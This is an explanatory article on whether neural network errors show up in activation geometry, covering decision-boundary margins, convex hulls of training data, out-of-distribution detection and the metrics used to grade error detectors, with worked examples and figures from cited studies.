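# Do neural network errors show up in the geometry of activations?

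## What do "near a boundary" and "outside the training data" mean?

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for one input is called an activation. Two numbers specify a point on a plane, three specify a point in a room, and sixty-four specify a point in a space that nobody can picture, but where distances and straight lines work as they do on paper. Each photograph or sentence therefore has a position at each layer, and researchers can measure its distance from others.

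Much research asks whether a network's mistakes gather at recognisable positions. If they did, an engineer could hold back a doubtful answer before anyone acted on it. The practical worry is silent failures, the term *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) uses for wrong predictions made with high confidence. Part of the problem, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) explains, is that most models are built on the assumption that later inputs will come from the same source as the training data, when in practice they may come from anywhere. The usual candidates for where errors gather are points near the border between two possible answers and points away from the training data, and both descriptions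 need a more precise definition.

### From a picture to a score

Image classifiers are the simplest case. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, has ten classes, among them cats, birds, ships and trucks. A classifier for it has two parts. The encoder, which is every layer except the last, turns the pixels into an activation z at the last hidden layer. The space of such activations is the feature space. The output layer then computes one raw score, or logit, for each class:

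logit of class i = w_i·z + b_i

Here w_i is a list of weights for class i, b_i is a single number, and the dot means "multiply coordinate by coordinate and add up". The network predicts the class with the highest logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The largest probability is the softmax confidence. A language model ends in much the same way, with one logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary.

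A decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest-scoring classes tie. Setting the logits of classes i and j equal gives

(w_i − w_j)·z + b_i − b_j = 0

This equation is linear, so its solutions form a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a flat sheet in higher dimensions. Boundaries in the last hidden layer are therefore flat. Only the part of the sheet where no third class scores higher is a real boundary. In pixel space, the same boundaries are generally curved because the encoder is not linear. In *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, Yousefzadeh (2022) followed a straight line between two cat photographs in pixel space and found that it became a strongly curved path in feature space.

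Flat boundaries make distance cheap to compute. The margin, the distance from an activation to the nearest boundary, is the smallest value over all rival classes j of

|(w_i − w_j)·z + b_i − b_j| / ‖w_i − w_j‖

where i is the predicted class and the double bars mean length. The top of the fraction is the gap between two logits. The bottom is the rate at which that gap shrinks as the point moves straight towards the tie. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, proved that the formula is exact for the nearest boundary. For more distant classes it gives a lower bound, since a third class may win at the spot where the tie would have been. Their test classifier took 0.53 milliseconds per image with or without this calculation, while a numerical search for the same distance took almost a second.

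Margin and confidence are related but different quantities. Doubling every weight and bias in the output layer doubles all the logit gaps, which raises confidence, but it doesn't move the boundaries, so the margin stays the same. A margin of 2 means little unless it is compared with other distances in the same feature space.

### Inside the data, or far from it

"Outside the training data" has at least two meanings. One is outside the convex hull, the smallest convex region containing all the training activations. In two dimensions, the hull is the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around a set of pins. Every point in it is a weighted average of training activations, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The distance from a new activation to the hull is its distance to the closest such average, which is zero if the activation is inside. Finding that average is a convex optimisation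 problem, so the search cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally the closest.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation and extrapolation using the convex hull of the training data. A model interpolates when a new point lies inside the hull or on its edge, and extrapolates when the point lies outside. (Machine-learning papers also say that a model "interpolates" when it fits its training data exactly, which is an unrelated use.) Researchers disagree about whether new inputs to real networks ever fall inside the hull. One source of confusion is that the hull can be much bigger than the region the data occupies. For example, a coiled thread has an intrinsic dimension of 1, meaning that one number is enough to locate any point along it, but its convex hull is a solid volume, most of which the thread never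 touches.

The other meaning is distance to the training examples. The simplest version is the distance to the nearest training activation. k-NN distance uses the k-th nearest instead, so a single stray example affects it less. Mahalanobis distance is measured from a mean and scaled by how much the data vary in each direction.

Yousefzadeh measured both the margin and the distance to the hull in a CIFAR-10 network whose last hidden layer has 64 numbers. The first test image, a cat, had a margin of 2.546 (the nearest other class was "bird") and lay 0.508 from the hull. Test image 732, a bird between parallel wires, had a margin of 0.3745 and lay 2.143 from the hull. When Yousefzadeh edited out the wires, the margin grew to 1.225 and the distance to the hull fell to 0.605. For this bird, being close to a boundary and being far from the training data went together, but one can occur without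 the other.

### Four points on a plane

A simple hypothetical network has two numbers in its last hidden layer and two classes, cat and dog. The cat logit is the first coordinate and the dog logit is always zero, so the boundary is the vertical line through the origin and the margin is the absolute value of the first coordinate. The cats in the training data form a round cluster centred on (3, 0), and the dogs form one centred on (−3, 0). Both clusters are dense, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction and no example more than 1.5 from its cluster's centre.

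(Real activations look a little different. Yousefzadeh points out that they usually cannot be negative, because a common operation called ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Sliding the whole picture up and to the right, and adjusting the bias to match, would fix that without changing a single distance.)

Now the network receives four new inputs. P lands at (0.2, 0), Q at (9, 0), R at (3, 4) and S at (3, 0.1). S is a photograph of a fox, and the network has no fox class.

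| Point | Margin | Softmax confidence | Distance to joint hull | Distance to nearest example (approx.) | Standard deviations from nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0 | 1.3 | 5.6 |
| Q (9, 0) | 9 | 0.9999 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 12 |
| R (3, 4) | 3 | 0.95 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 8 |
| S (3, 0.1) | 3 | 0.95 | 0 | close to 0 | 0.2 |

P is almost on the boundary, which makes it a textbook doubtful case. It is also inside the hull, because the rubber band around both clusters encloses the empty space between them. The hull test therefore counts P as interpolation, even though no training example is near it. If each class had its own hull, P would be outside both.

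*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for doubt about an input. The input may be ambiguous, which more training data will not fix, or the training set may lack similar examples, which more data will fix. A smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9 is ambiguous however many digits the network has seen. The margin does not separate these cases. Distance to training examples helps, because an ambiguous input of a familiar kind can be near a boundary and still have many training examples close to it.

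Q is far from everything and has the highest confidence of the four. High confidence far from the training data also occurs beyond this toy example. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a mild condition on a ReLU network's weights, scaling up almost any input far enough brings the confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 1. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so far enough out along any ray the input stays within one linear piece, where the gaps between logits keep growing in proportion to distance. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded. But it shows that we can't assume confidence generally falls with distance.

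The problem at R is different. The point is 8 standard deviations from the nearest centre, but its logit is exactly that of an average cat, because the output layer gives the second coordinate no weight. The directions that the output layer ignores form its null space. Real networks have large null spaces. With 64 features and ten classes, for example, at least 54 independent directions have no effect on any logit. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) concludes that a network cannot distinguish two inputs whose features differ only along these directions. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends the idea to directions that change the output only slightly. No score computed from the logits can detect movement along the null space, but a distance measured in feature space can, and *ViM* (2022) uses the component that the logits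 discard to detect unfamiliar inputs.

Of the four inputs, only S, the fox, is certain to be an error, since neither available answer is right. Yet it looks ordinary by every measure in the table. It has a large margin, lies inside the hull and is surrounded by cats, because the encoder has discarded whatever distinguishes this fox from a cat. Mukhoti and colleagues call this problem feature collapse and demonstrate it in an experiment. They trained networks on handwritten digits, some of them ambiguous, and then gave them pictures of clothing. In two older designs, LeNet and VGG-16, the estimated density of training data around the clothing overlapped with the density around the digits. In a ResNet-18 trained with a constraint on how much its layers can stretch distances, the two separated. How often cases like S occur therefore depends partly on how the network was built, and no measurement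 in the same feature space can recover a difference that the encoder has discarded.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither high uncertainty nor a large distance in feature space means that an input came from outside the training distribution. For example, P could be a blurry image of a cat, and Q could be an image of an unusually cat-like cat.

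### What counts as a failure

The fox is an example of only one kind of failure. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) sorts the errors of image classifiers by where the input came from, using the example of a made-up classifier that tells apes from bears.

Networks make some mistakes on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. For example, an ape in a photo may be half hidden, or the network may have learned the classes imperfectly.

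Other mistakes follow a covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but one of the known labels is still correct. Examples include an ape of a breed missing from the training set and a medical scan from an unfamiliar machine. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) formally defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of labels given an input stays the same. A covariate shift is not itself an error, since a good classifier may still label the shifted inputs correctly.

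Under a new-class shift, which many papers call semantic shift, no available label is correct. If the ape-and-bear classifier is given a meerkat or a photograph of a house number, any label it chooses is wrong. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) notes that engineers normally expect a model to generalise across covariate shift but to decline to answer under new-class shift. For example, a driving system should flag a bicycle if bicycles were not among its classes, whereas at night the classes are familiar and the danger is that performance drops (adapted from *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, 2024). Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution, and inputs under either kind of shift are called out-of-distribution, or OOD.

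Language models can also fail in ways that this scheme was not designed for. A model may answer a very familiar question incorrectly, for example by naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. It may also give accurate instructions for making a nerve agent, which are unsafe even though they contain nothing false. Neither problem corresponds to a boundary in the output layer, because those boundaries only separate one token from another. A near-tie between "big" and "large" is harmless, for example, while every token in a false statement can score far above the alternatives.

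To look for truth or safety in feature space, researchers therefore have to draw their own boundary. They collect activations, label each one (for example, by whether the corresponding statement was true), and train a small classifier, called a probe, on them. If the probe is linear, its boundary is also flat, and the margin formula still applies. But even if a probe can separate true statements from false ones, the network may not use that difference when it generates text.

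### Grading a warning signal

Researchers judge each of these distances by how well it separates bad cases from good ones. Three metrics for this recur in the research.

Suppose a classifier labels five pictures, and its answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, and the wrong answer has the lower confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. In general, AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Some papers count wrong answers as positive and right ones as negative, while others count unfamiliar inputs as positive and familiar ones as negative. A high AUROC on one of these tasks does not guarantee a high AUROC on the other.

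AURC measures the error rate among the answers a user keeps after rejecting the doubtful ones, averaged over how many are kept. If the user keeps only the most confident of the five answers, the error rate is 0. It is also 0 for the top two, then 1/3 for three, 1/4 for four and 2/5 for all five. The average is about 0.20, and lower is better. (Jaeger and colleagues join the points with straight lines, which gives 0.16 here; with thousands of pictures the difference is tiny.) Even a perfect ordering, with both errors at the bottom, would give an average of 0.13, because the classifier still makes two mistakes. AURC therefore depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the warning signal's ordering of the answers, whereas AUROC measures only the ordering.

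AURC also penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. Moving the first error up two places, to the top of the list, raises AURC from 0.20 to 0.50. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a defect. It proposes an alternative, AUGRC, which divides the accepted errors by all the inputs, not just the accepted ones. On the same five pictures, the same move raises AUGRC from 0.16 to 0.24.

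FPR95 measures a detector at a single threshold, the one that lets 95% of in-distribution inputs through. It is the share of OOD inputs that also get through. If 19 of 20 familiar pictures pass and 6 of 10 unfamiliar ones do too, the FPR95 is 60%. Liu and Qin got a similar result when they showed photographs of house numbers to a network trained on CIFAR-10 and used softmax confidence as the warning signal. The FPR95 was 59.5%, despite a high AUROC of 0.913.

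## Do errors lie close to decision boundaries?

At a decision boundary, the network gives its top two classes equal probability. If its probabilities are accurate, whichever class it picks will be wrong at least half the time. Further from the boundary, one class becomes more probable than the other, and errors should become rarer.

The relationship is easiest to work out with two classes. Suppose the cat logit is the first coordinate of the activation and the dog logit is minus that coordinate. The gap between the logits is then twice the margin, m. With two classes this gap is also the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the predicted class. Suppose too that the network is calibrated, meaning that 80% of its answers with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. The chance of an error is then

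1 / (1 + e^(2m))

This is 50% on the boundary, 26.9% at a margin of 0.5, 11.9% at 1 and 1.8% at 2.

### Error rates and error counts

Under the formula, the error rate is highest near the boundary. Most errors can still lie farther away if few inputs land near the boundary, though people often take the formula to mean otherwise.

Suppose that 5% of inputs have a margin of 0.5 and the other 95% have a margin of 2. Out of 10,000 inputs, the 500 near ones produce about 134 errors and the 9,500 far ones produce about 171. A near input is 15 times as likely to be wrong, but 56% of all errors still come from the far group. An engineer who sent the near group to human reviewers would catch 44% of the errors by checking 5% of the inputs. At these error rates, most errors come from the near group only when it exceeds about 6.3% of inputs.

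Statisticians have long used a "margin condition" in their theory, which limits how many inputs lie close to the decision boundary. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) states that if inputs are unlikely enough to fall near the boundary, an algorithm that estimates the boundary well should make few mistakes.

Real networks have to be measured. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a ResNet-18, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10. It made 708 errors on 10,000 test images. Sorting the images by softmax confidence gives the following picture:

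| Images, by confidence | Number of images | Errors | Error rate | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 1,000 | 425 | 42.5% | 60% |
| Next tenth | 1,000 | 185 | 18.5% | 26% |
| Next tenth | 1,000 | 55 | 5.5% | 8% |
| Next fifth | 2,000 | 35 | 1.8% | 5% |
| Top half | 5,000 | 8 | 0.2% | 1% |

Both claims are true in this network, where the least confident images have the highest error rate and account for most of the errors. This was a single training run on a fairly easy dataset, but a much simpler system shows a similar pattern. *Lightweight Machine Learning for Classifying Disaster-Related Social Media Posts* (2026) used a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, and ranked its answers by the gap between the two highest scores. Accuracy was 50%, 77%, 92%, 97% and 99%, going from the fifth of posts with the smallest gaps to the fifth with the largest. About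 58% of the errors were in the fifth with the smallest gaps.

### Softmax confidence as an error detector

The usual way to use this pattern goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016). *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* tested how well the softmax confidence of trained classifiers separated their right answers from their wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.97 on MNIST handwritten digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes.

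In the same experiments, softmax confidence was a poor guide to the actual chance of being right. On wrong answers it averaged 86% for the digits, 80% for CIFAR-10 and 66% for CIFAR-100. Confidence can be far too high on right and wrong answers alike and still be lower on the wrong ones. Gogulapati's network shows the same pattern. On one set of 1,000 images its average confidence was 98.1%, which implies about 19 errors, but it made 76. Its AUROC on the test set was still 0.923, about what Hendrycks and Gimpel had found on CIFAR-10 a decade earlier.

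Softmax confidence does somewhat worse with larger models on harder images. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, on 77 altered or unusually difficult test sets, including blurred and noisy photographs, artistic renditions, and natural photographs that tend to fool classifiers. Softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 for two of the models, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B, and 0.83 for a third, EfficientNet-B4.

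### Where confidence and margin part

Softmax confidence and the margin always rank inputs in the same order when there are two classes, but they can rank them differently when there are more, for two reasons. First, the margin divides the logit gap by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, which varies between pairs of classes. Second, softmax confidence depends on every class, while the margin depends only on the predicted class and the class across the nearest decision boundary.

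For example, suppose image A has nine rival classes, each 2 logits below the top class, and image B has only one serious rival, 1 logit below. Softmax confidence is 45% for A and 73% for B, so B looks safer, even though A has the larger logit gap. Multiplying every logit by 4 doesn't move any decision boundary, but it raises the confidence to 99.7% for A and 98.2% for B, so A now looks safer.

Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, consider this sensitivity to scale a serious flaw, because no scale is the correct one. They proved that as the logits grow, the softmax ordering approaches the ordering by logit gap, which doesn't depend on scale. They also simulated four round clusters of points, one per class, and used each score to reject a fifth of the points. The points rejected by softmax confidence were mostly around the centre, where all four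 classes meet, while those rejected by the margin lay all along the boundaries. The margin let fewer errors through, even after small random shifts to the points. After large shifts had thoroughly mixed the classes, it was better only if the user rejected many points.

*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) proves that if softmax confidence equals the true chance of being right for every input, no other score can rank answers better. If the classes below the top two also have negligible probability, the logit gap ranks them equally well. The gap can therefore do better than softmax confidence only when the network's probabilities are wrong, which they often are. On ImageNet, switching from softmax confidence to the gap lowered AURC from 0.033 to 0.023 for a classifier called EVA, and from 0.091 to 0.048 for a version of CLIP, which classifies images by matching them to written descriptions.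 On Amazon product reviews, the gap did slightly worse than softmax confidence, with an AURC of 0.124 against 0.122.

Whether boundary distance or softmax confidence ranks errors better seems to depend on the model and the data. Shin and Kim tested the detector that Liu and Qin built from boundary distances. On the same three ImageNet models, its AUROC was 0.82, 0.83 and 0.81, below that of softmax confidence each time. On a CIFAR-100 network, its AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.79 for softmax confidence.

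The error rate at a given distance from the boundary can also differ between classes. In Gogulapati's network, confusions between cats and dogs made up almost a fifth of all errors. *ALSA* (2025) plotted the logits of a two-class model and found that one class still had errors at distances where the other had almost none. A single distance threshold for all classes will therefore be too lax for some and too strict for others.

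And a large logit gap may have little to do with the object in the picture. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested two versions of CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP, on pictures of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. Replacing the background behind a bird changed the gap. When they set a threshold on the gap meant to accept about 80% of the images, the acceptance rate for the worst-off combination of bird and background was 13 to 22 percentage points below the average, depending on the model. The gap still ranked errors better than the highest logit alone, but it partly measured whether the bird and the background were evidence for the same answer.

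### Why unfamiliar inputs often land near a boundary

Softmax confidence also tends to drop on images unlike anything in the training set, even though the softmax formula doesn't measure how familiar an image is. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) trace this effect to two properties of trained networks.

One is the layout of the boundaries. If the bias is small, the logit of class i is roughly

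‖w_i‖ × ‖z‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the activation z and the class's weight vector w_i. Pearce and colleagues found that trained networks have weight vectors of similar length that spread out almost evenly, so with three classes they point about 120 degrees apart. Each class's training examples form a cluster far out along its own direction. The middle, where the boundaries meet, is left mostly empty, and confidence there is low.

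The other is that the encoder's later layers respond to features that distinguish the training classes and discard most of the rest. An image of something outside those classes usually has few of these features, or has them in unusual combinations. Its activation is then short or points between the class directions, and either brings it closer to a boundary.

To test whether layout matters, Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on three classes of handwritten digits, with its output weights either free to train or fixed in various arrangements. Accuracy was around 99.5% in every case, but the network was good at telling digits from pictures of clothing only when the weights were evenly spread or free to train. To test the filter, they gave a digit classifier about 100 million random black-and-white patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence were noisy but had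 visible traces of digits.

Both mechanisms can fail. Pearce and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each of five image datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. A score based on the softmax probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.884, while an estimate of how densely the training activations filled the surrounding space had 0.926. They attribute the difference of 4.2 percentage points mainly to extrapolation, where an input lands in a region of high confidence that contains no training data, and partly to ambiguous training images. They attribute the 7.4 points between the density estimate and a perfect score to overlap, where unfamiliar inputs land among the training activations. This split depends on the density estimate being good, since any flaw in it would count as overlap. When they instead fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network on five other datasets, almost all of these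 failures disappeared.

### Distance measured in pixels

All of these margins are distances in feature space. The change to the image itself that would flip a prediction is usually tiny. *RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) estimated the smallest such change for a ResNet-18, measuring each change by the most that any single pixel value moved. The median was 0.00089 for correctly classified images and 0.00017 for misclassified ones. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, both figures are less than a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, which is about 0.004.

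Such tiny changes can work because an image has so many pixels. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose changing any one of them by 0.001 moves the logit gap by 0.001, up or down depending on the direction of the change. Choosing the most damaging direction for every number would move the gap by about 3, which is often enough to change the answer. If the directions were random, most of the effects would cancel out, and the gap would typically move by about 0.06.

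Nearly all images lie very close to a decision boundary in pixel space, so closeness alone does little to distinguish errors. Relative closeness is more informative. In Yan and Weng's test, misclassified images were about five times closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and ranking images by this distance gave an AUROC of 0.83. They then retrained the network to resist small changes to its input, which roughly quadrupled the median distance for correct images and tripled it for wrong ones. The AUROC did not improve, because both groups had moved away from the boundary.

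Yan and Weng then designed a training method that pushes correctly classified images away from the boundary and pulls misclassified ones towards it. In networks trained this way, pixel distance had a higher AUROC than softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 (0.96 against 0.94) but a lower one on ImageNet (0.85 against 0.87). Pixel distance also takes longer to compute, although their fastest approximation processed 825 images a second, compared with 952 for softmax confidence.

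### When the shortest distance misleads

The shortest path from an input to a decision boundary is the smallest change that would alter the prediction. Ordinary disturbances, such as sensor noise or a data-entry mistake, need not follow that path. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, therefore argue that the shortest distance is not a valid measure of how well a prediction withstands them. The relevant measure is the probability that a realistic disturbance moves the input across a boundary.

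An input's distance from a decision boundary can be a poor guide to its risk of error, partly because noise can be larger in some directions than in others. Suppose an instrument takes two readings, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second. One input is 0.5 from a boundary that it could cross only if the second reading changed. That would take an error five times the typical size, which happens less than once in a million readings. Another input is twice as far from a boundary, at a distance of 1, but in the direction of the first reading, so noise carries it across 16% of the time.

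The shape of a boundary also affects how often noise carries a point across it, even at the same distance. Suppose noise on a plane has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A point at distance 1 from a straight boundary crosses it 16% of the time. A point at the centre of a circular region of radius 1 is also at distance 1 from the boundary, but it leaves the region 61% of the time because every direction leads out. Conversely, a point can be very close to a thin sliver of another class, but random noise will rarely move it into the sliver.

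In the last hidden layer each boundary is flat, so curvature is less of an issue, but several boundaries can still surround a point. The margin measures only the distance to the nearest one, whereas softmax confidence also drops as more boundaries come close. Direction remains a problem because the encoder stretches some directions much more than others, so noise that is even across the pixels can be very uneven in feature space.

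Scher and Trügler instead model the disturbances expected in a particular application, draw many random samples of them, and count how often the prediction changes. Their example is an insurer that must show a rejected customer that slightly different inputs would not have changed the decision. The method works without access to the model's internals, but it is practical only for inputs with few values, which rules out photographs.

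### Confident errors

Some errors lie far from every boundary, and any margin threshold that catches them would also reject many correct answers. Even a network with perfect probabilities should make a few such errors. The calculation at the start of this section assumed a calibrated network, and the far group still contained 171 errors, all with a confidence of 98.2%.

The number of confident errors varies widely between systems. Only 8 of the 708 errors in Gogulapati's network were in the more confident half of its answers. *CropCop* (2026), a classifier for 120 plant-health categories, made 82 errors with a confidence above 95% on its own test set, 18 above 99% and none above 99.9%. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) studied a network that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs. The network has no classes and so no decision boundaries, but it outputs a confidence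 score. It failed on 64% of image pairs in the least confident quarter and 6% in the most confident quarter. It still failed on 12.2% of pairs in the more confident half.

Training choices also affect the number of confident errors. Label smoothing, a common technique, trains a network towards softened targets, such as 90% "cat" instead of 100%. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) found more confident errors as the smoothing increased, although softer targets might be expected to reduce overconfidence. On a mixture of ImageNet photographs and sketches, errors became much more common among the most confident tenth of answers, and many of the additional errors were on sketches.

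Some apparent errors are mistakes in the labels, so a confident "error" may sometimes be a correct answer. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) scored 103 models on ImageNet-Hard, a set of images chosen because models tend to get them wrong. For the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of the errors were on images that later checks had marked as mislabelled. The share is probably lower in ordinary test sets, since choosing images that models get wrong also tends to pick out mislabelled ones.

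Others are real, and the activation may contain signs of them that the confidence score does not reflect. Shin and Kim point out that softmax confidence is a single number computed from many features. ViT-B/16 has 768 features, and from any given activation there are 767 mutually perpendicular directions in which a small step barely changes the confidence. In the VGGT study, a probe trained on the network's internal features separated failures from successes in the more confident half with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.70 for the network's own confidence. Shin and Kim's detector checks for unusual values in directions that have little effect on softmax confidence, but they acknowledge that it cannot catch an input whose activation is entirely typical of the wrong class.

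## Do new inputs fall inside the convex hull of the training data?

New images almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data. All 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10 lie outside the convex hull of its 50,000 training photographs, but a good classifier still labels more than 90% of them correctly.

Many researchers had explained the success of neural networks as interpolation, in which a network fills in the gaps between its training examples. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of neural networks, told Hoffmann in *'Not on the Best Path'* that networks interpolate well but extrapolate poorly. Balestriero and colleagues disputed the interpolation account in 2021. They argued that in more than about 100 dimensions a new input almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training data, so the models in use extrapolate nearly all the time. Since some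 of these models outperform people, they concluded that extrapolation isn't necessarily bad and is a poor guide to how well a model will perform. The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk summarised LeCun's view as the claim that everything is extrapolation in high dimensions.

Earlier that year, Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, had reported that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lay outside the hull in pixel space. The CIFAR-10 test images also lay outside it in the 64-dimensional feature space of a trained ResNet. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, later reported the same for CIFAR-100 and some medical images.

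### Testing whether a point is inside

To test whether a new point x is inside the hull of training points x₁ to x_N, a computer looks for nonnegative weights λ₁ to λ_N that satisfy

λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N = x and λ₁ + … + λ_N = 1

Finding such weights, or showing that none exist, is a linear programme, a standard type of problem in which all the conditions are linear. With 30 features and 50,000 training images, the problem has 31 equations and 50,000 unknown weights, which a computer can handle.

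Suppose the training points are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). The point (1, 1) is inside their hull, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. To reach (3, 3), the last two weights would each have to be 0.75, which would make the first −0.5. Weights can't be negative, so (3, 3) is outside. The line x + y = 5 also shows this, because all three training points are on one side of it and (3, 3) is on the other. In any number of dimensions, either valid weights exist or a flat separating plane does, never both. Yousefzadeh tested membership by looking for such a plane.

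### Why high dimension empties the hull

Balestriero and colleagues ran CIFAR images through a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, which gives each image 512 features. They kept only 10, 20 or 30 features, chosen at random, and measured the share of test images inside the convex hull of the training images. The share was 92% with 10 features, 21% with 20 and 0% with 30. An image outside the hull with 30 features is also outside it with all 512, because a weighted average of training images that matched the image on all 512 features would also match it on those 30.

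A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows why the share falls so fast. Suppose the N training points come from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, so each coordinate is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A new point x lies at distance r from the centre, and a plane passes through x perpendicular to the line from the centre. If every training point is on the centre's side of this plane, so is every weighted average of them, and x is outside the hull. So x can be inside only if at least one training point lies on or beyond the plane.

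Measured along the line from the centre to x, each training point's position is a single draw from a standard bell curve, however large d is. It reaches r with probability Q(r), the upper tail of the normal distribution. The expected number of training points beyond the plane is therefore N × Q(r), and the chance that there is at least one cannot be larger than that. This gives

chance that x is inside the hull ≤ N × Q(r)

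The dimension d affects r. The squared length of x is the sum of d squared coordinates that average 1 each, so r is typically close to √d. Each extra dimension moves new points further from the origin, while the spread of the training points along any one direction stays the same.

| Features (d) | Typical distance from centre (√d) | Expected training points beyond the plane, out of 50,000 | CIFAR test images inside the hull |
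|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.16 | 39 | 92% |
| 20 | 4.47 | 0.19 | 21% |
| 30 | 5.48 | 0.001 | 0% |

With 10 features, the bound is above 1, so it rules nothing out. With 20 features, a point at the typical distance has at most a 19% chance of being inside the hull. The measured share of points inside can be higher because distances vary and points closer to the centre are more likely to be inside. Averaging over all distances gives an upper limit on this share of about 46% with 20 features and 6% with 30.

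The features of a real network are correlated and have different scales, but this alone does not affect the bound. Stretching or rotating the space moves the training points and the new point together, so if the new point was a weighted average of the training points, it still is. The bound therefore applies to any Gaussian cloud that is not completely flat in some direction. Real features, however, are not exactly Gaussian. When Balestriero and colleagues put MNIST digits through the same network, 14% of the test images were inside the hull with 30 features, above the 6% limit, although the figure varied widely with the choice of features.

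Training the network did not bring CIFAR images inside the hull. In a ResNet-18 with random weights, the shares were 88%, 23% and 0%, much the same as in the trained network. More data helped only a little. With a million ImageNet training images, 20 times as many as in CIFAR, 26% of ImageNet test images were inside with 20 features and 1% with 30. If the 64 features in Yousefzadeh's network were Gaussian, you would need about 1.6 quadrillion training images to expect even one to lie beyond the plane for a typical test image.

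When data has few dimensions, many new inputs can fall inside the hull. Yousefzadeh and Mollick found 46% of test cases inside the hull for a dataset from FICO, a credit-scoring company. The rest were outside by an average of only 1.5% of the hull's diameter, the largest distance between any two points in it.

### Which dimension counts

Photographs occupy only a small part of pixel space, since most arrangements of pixels look like static. Their intrinsic dimension may also be much lower than their number of pixels. If only the intrinsic dimension mattered, new images might fall inside the hull more often than the number of pixels suggests.

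Balestriero and colleagues tested this with artificial data, first drawing points from Gaussians in different numbers of dimensions. A new point had about an even chance of falling inside the convex hull with roughly 10 training points in two dimensions and 250 in seven. They then drew points from a curve that wound around the corners of a simplex, the general version of a triangle or tetrahedron. The curve's intrinsic dimension is always 1, but as the curve wound through more dimensions, the number of training points needed still grew about as fast as it had for the Gaussians.

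In a third simulation, they placed a four-dimensional Gaussian in spaces with more and more dimensions. The extra dimensions did not change how often new samples fell inside the convex hull, because the data stayed in the same four-dimensional flat subspace. They concluded that this frequency depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains all the data.

Weighted averages of points on a coiled thread generally fall off the thread, so its convex hull is mostly empty space. A new point on the thread can lie between two nearby training points and still not be a weighted average of any training points. In the flat slice, every weighted average of training points stays in the slice, however many dimensions the surrounding space has.

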